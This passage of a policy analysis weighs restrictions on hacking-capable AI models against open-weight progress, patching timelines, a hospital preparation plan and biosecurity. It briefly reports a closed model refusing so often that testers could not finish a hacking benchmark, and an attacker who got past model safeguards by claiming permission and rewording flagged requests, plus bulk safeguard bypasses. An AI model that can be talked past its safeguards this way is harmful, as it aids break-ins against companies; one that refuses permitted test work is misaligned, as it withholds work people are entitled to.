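| Sign | What to watch for | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked weights | copies on message boards and file-sharing networks | assume amateurs have the model and give defenders full access |
| Stolen weights | unexplained data transfers, or a private service that behaves just like the model | warn governments and likely targets, even without proof |
| Copying through outputs | many accounts sending systematic questions | close the accounts and limit detailed answers |
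| An open rival | a new open-weight model that passes the trigger test | move to the next stage for that ability |

Leaks have ended restrictions faster than anything else. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered the model as a hosted service, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Glasswing's partners use Mythos through Anthropic and cloud companies, so a careless partner can lose a password but not the weights. Anthropic can cancel a stolen password, whereas Meta could do nothing about the leaked copies of LLaMA.

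Theft is harder to notice, because a spy agency or criminal gang has reason to keep its copy secret. Copying a model through its outputs is easier to spot, because the copier has to ask many questions. It also yields only a weaker imitation. Products that return only patches give a copier less to learn from.

### Whether open-weight progress makes restriction pointless

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can't win by keeping dangerous models from bad actors. Kimi K2.5 came out in late January, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and was competitive with it on structured hacking tasks. Uren recommends that governments improve the security of public and private systems to prepare for a world in which everyone runs a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

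Uren also describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. His requests were often vague, and the models filled in the technical work. He told them he had permission to test the systems. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and got what he wanted. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine.

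The case is good evidence that restricting the newest models won't stop ordinary break-ins. It is weaker evidence against restricting Mythos Preview, whose main danger was finding and exploiting flaws nobody knew about. Uren acknowledges that Kimi K2.5 was worse at this than the closed models. The article appeared on 26 June, before any open-weight model had finished AISI's 32-step attack. The case also supports OpenAI's decision to verify its users, since a request alone doesn't show whether they have permission.

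Anthropic answers that the restriction gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Three to seven months is long enough to fix a browser that updates itself, as long as its makers start at once, but far too short for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years. Uren is therefore right that a restriction can't replace better security, but wrong to treat a short delay as worthless.

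The value of this delay depends partly on how many of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed by November. Anthropic's June figure counts flaws found, many of which had not yet been repaired. If users had received most of the fixes by November, the restriction prevented amateurs with Kimi K3.1 Pro from exploiting most of those flaws, but if most were still unrepaired, those amateurs could look for the same ones.

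## Fitting defensive work into the time available

A delay is useful only if defenders finish something before the adaptation buffer runs out.

### When the buffer starts and ends

Toner measures the buffer from a clear forecast of a dangerous capability to its wide availability, so it can start well before any model has the capability. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, but that lag is only the last part of the buffer. If testers clearly forecast a hacking capability six months before the first closed model had it, defenders would have ten to thirteen months.

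Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions can delay its end. She supports the present pattern, in which developers keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting can make the buffer start earlier. For example, companies can run trials to measure how much their models help people develop biological weapons. When she wrote her essay, Toner thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

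She also explains how the strategy could fail. Society might have to deal with several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and the possible loss of control over AI systems. Even if the threats came one at a time, utilities might prove too hard to reform, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Better software around Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar effect in Booz Allen's tests. If that happened with a downloadable model, the buffer would end without warning.

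### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) takes as given who has the AI and sorts defensive work by the point at which it interrupts the harm. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to a company's staff, then sells the company's secrets to a foreign government.

Avoidance makes the attempt harder or more expensive. For example, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company could let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy reduces the damage once the attack has worked. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so the buyer can't rely on what it bought.

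Remedies are especially valuable when it is unclear how long the buffer will last. A hospital's backup generator, for example, works no matter when attackers hit the power grid or which AI model they used.

### The case for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

The opposing view is that adaptation can't protect people from the worst attacks, so governments have to keep the means out of terrorists' hands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States can deter one another by threatening retaliation, but "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, are less predictable. The paper therefore proposes three ways for governments to limit what such groups can do.

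- Compute security means knowing where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would need a licence for each sale, inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyer said, and the chips themselves could report their location and shut down if somebody moved them.
- Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from terrorists and from employees who believe the weights should be public.
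- AI security means safeguards on the models people can use, such as training them to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking who the customers are.

They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist. They think publication could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use a biological weapon.

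Toner objects to the goal of preventing access indefinitely when a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, but not to any of these measures as part of a wider plan.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in AI Frontiers, disputes the nuclear comparison. A group of countries can control a technology only if it holds something that others need and can't get elsewhere. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, but AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, yet smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs. However, Horowitz and Kahn are mainly concerned with competition between states, and they treat the danger of AI helping unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction as uncertain. Their argument is therefore weaker on terrorism than on export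 controls.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, worry more about the loss of liberty. They think a lasting ban would require licences for releasing models, limits on open weights and perhaps limits on where researchers may work. The American government once classed encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and investigated a programmer for releasing it, then gave up most of those restrictions. They also think that if society relies on a ban and neglects other defences, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could do more damage than if there had been no ban.

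But these two authors admit that American governments have invested little in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Building it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This weakens their case in practice, because a few months help little if nobody uses them to build defenses.

All the critics accept that short delays can help. Toner favours them, Horowitz and Kahn say export controls provide a window of time, and Kapoor and Narayanan think testing before release could help defenders prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues want restrictions to last, but they concede that no company can realistically keep its secrets from a superpower and that location checks on chips would only reduce smuggling. Toner says that, when pressed, many people who call for nonproliferation want a delay of a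 year or two. The disagreement is about what happens after such a delay, and it depends partly on how long the defensive work takes.

### How long the work takes

Installing the fix takes up most of the time needed to defend against software flaws that attackers are already using. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch such a flaw completely, up from 32 the year before. The study's roughly 13,000 organisations had completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Moody's found a median of 87 days, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026).

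Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that organisations closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of cases to deal with had grown 7.7-fold in four years. Abbasi was writing for Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the Verizon study. After 28 days, 35% of cases were still open, and 9% had no fix in prospect. These data predate the surge in flaws found by AI, so the delays may have grown since.

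Hendrycks and colleagues write that utilities and other critical services sometimes leave software unpatched for years or decades, because the system can't stop running, its maker has gone out of business or other equipment needs the old version. An attack that burns out a power grid's transformers could also leave the operator waiting years for new ones.

Hospitals also have trouble updating their systems in time. In 2014 the British government told English hospital trusts to plan to move off Windows XP by April 2015. About 5% of the health service's devices still used XP in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware struck. Many newer machines were vulnerable too, although Microsoft had released a fix for them 59 days earlier.

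In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen for customers who ask for parts of a dangerous pathogen. President Biden's order of October 2023 called for screening rules. The White House published them six months later, and they were due to apply to federally funded researchers from April 2025. Less than two weeks after the rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

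Developing a vaccine for a new virus used to take many years. The mumps vaccine, licensed in 1967, took about four years and was the fastest until COVID-19. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and they built on years of earlier research.

| Task | Documented time | Fits in 4 to 7 months? | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a fix for a serious open-source flaw | 2 weeks on average | yes, if somebody is free to do it | when the flaw is found |
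| Installing fixes for flaws already in use by attackers | median 43 or 87 days | mostly | when the fix appears |
| Moving hospitals off an old operating system | over 3 years | no | before the capability exists |
| Patching or replacing equipment in utilities | years, sometimes decades | no | before the capability exists |
| Bringing in DNA screening rules | about 18 months | no | before the capability exists |
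| Developing a vaccine for a new virus | 11 months to 4 years | no | before the capability exists |

The two-week figure comes from Anthropic and applies to serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. Laws would belong near the bottom of the table, since the federal deepfake law took more than seven years. Even a ready-made fix can go unused for longer. LinkedIn still wasn't using bcrypt, a password-hashing function, 13 years after its release.

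### How quickly developers fixed the flaws AI found

The first partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but outsiders can't tell how many they have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public figures leave out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own products. The figures cover flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

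*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws and knew of fixes for 97, or 6%. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 61% of those early reports still had no known fix more than five months later.

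Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are duplicates or describe bugs not worth fixing, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release unannounced. The two-week average per fix is consistent with these figures if it counts only the flaws that maintainers fixed.

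Critics think the record is worse. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, noted in June that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic hadn't released enough detail for anyone to check its figures. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. However, most of those findings were candidates that Anthropic hadn't yet reported to maintainers, who couldn't be expected to fix them. Cornelißen also thinks part of the criticism misreads the numbers.

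Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, took the figure of 217 fixed flaws from Anthropic's ledger, which is more detailed than the dashboard that shows 629. The two counts already differed in September, when Garrity reports that the ledger showed 202 and the dashboard 421. Depending on which count is right, maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the reported flaws by November.

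Many of the flaws are also less urgent than they first seemed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor, and have yet to assess nine. Garrity adds that attackers have used only two of 442 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic. That is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since flaws also go unused when they are fixed in time.

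Defensive work is short of people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October, of which people had checked about 6,000. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. According to Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026), the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Unpaid volunteers do most of that work, and the foundation wanted them to feel free to take a break.

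Money may help a little. TNW (2026) reported that in August Anthropic put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security. The credits pay for AI, so they will help most where a model can write and test the fix, so that a volunteer only has to do the final check.

Companies seem to fix flaws much faster when the people who find them can also change the code. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic product used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, about 100 a day. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. However, these counts include flaws of different severity, and the first combines fixes by many companies.

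Each fix then has to reach users before attackers learn from it. Researchers usually wait about 45 days after a fix before publishing details of the flaw. That wait now gives less protection because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, as *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) explains. In June the US government cut its patching deadline to three days, according to *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026). Judging by the medians above, most organisations take much longer than that to patch.

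### A seven-month plan for a group of hospitals

Suppose a group of hospitals started preparing in December 2026 for amateurs who can break into a hardened network. The forecast is that open weights with that capability will appear between March and September 2027, with an even chance that amateurs can afford to use it by the end of June. Because the weights could appear as early as March, the measures that limit damage have to be ready by the end of February.

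Patches also need a deadline, because writing a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes another 43 to 87 days, for a total of 57 to 101 days. At the slower pace, the software's maker must hear about the flaw by 21 March for a fix to be in place by 30 June.

| Month | Main work | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | list every system and its supplier; order replacements for the oldest | each system has a named person responsible for it |
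| January 2027 | patch everything reachable from the internet; require a second login step | no flaw known to be in use by attackers stays open for more than three days |
| February | cut equipment that can't be patched off from the internet and office computers; test the backups | staff have restored a whole department's records |
| March | scan the hospitals' own software with the best model available; report flaws in suppliers' products | the last reports go out by the 21st |
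| April | install new fixes every week; isolate products whose suppliers have no fix | every reported flaw has a fix or a stopgap |
| May | hire testers to attack a copy of the network with the best open model | the hospitals have closed every route the testers found |
| June | run a ward for two days without computers | patients get their medicines and test results on time |

Isolation comes before most of the patching because many patches will be late. If a hospital fixed its flaws at a steady rate and took a median of 87 days, nearly a quarter would still be open after six months. With a median of 43 days, about 5% would be. The 9% long tail in the Qualys data suggests that a steady rate is optimistic, since some machines never get the fix.

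Most of the replacements ordered in December will arrive after June, so the old machines need to be isolated until then. If an open model passes the test early, the hospitals should bring the June exercise forward and isolate unpatched products at once. Many hospitals have no staff who could do the scanning in March, so a national health service or a supplier would have to do it.

### Whether open models help defenders more

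Open weights help defenders as well as attackers, and people who work on them disagree about which side gains more. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues for openness. His company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and he says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that tests models, calls this overstated. In TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

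SaferAI's tests show why attackers like such models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. Some closed models have weak safeguards too. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a company can repair a model that runs on its own servers.

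How much open weights help defenders depends on what else they could use. A large bank can apply for vetted access to a closed model that is just as good, so open weights add little to its defences. They add much more for a volunteer who maintains free software, or for a company in a country that loses access to American models, as foreign users of Fable 5 did in June. Attackers have the most to gain, because the companies that offer closed models are trying to keep them out.

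Kapoor and Narayanan's example of free flaw-finding tools that came to be used mainly for defense is encouraging, but those tools had years to spread and a security industry to pay for them. A firm with its own programmers can quickly put open models to defensive use. A hospital depends on its suppliers to do that work, and attackers won't wait for them. For the next year or two, Papadatos is probably right about hospitals and utilities, while Delangue's argument fits technology companies.

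### Why better models may not be enough in biology

A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. In biology, defenders first have to find out what is making people ill, then develop a treatment, test it, manufacture it and distribute it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this gives the attacker a large advantage, particularly because a virus copies itself. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, long before a new vaccine is ready.

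Better AI for defenders would speed up only some of these steps. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Designing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the rest, although AI might shorten trials somewhat by picking better candidates.

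Defenders can do more before an attack, because some protections work against many pathogens. Toner lists stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment, outbreak monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine. Kapoor and Narayanan also propose making attacks harder to carry out by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

Almost none of this work can be done in four to seven months, so the argument for longer restrictions is stronger in biology than in hacking. A rule against publishing expert-level virology models would also restrict ordinary users less than one aimed at hacking, as is the case with filtering training data. But the rule would protect people only while every capable developer obeyed it, and the masks and monitoring would still be useful if one didn't.
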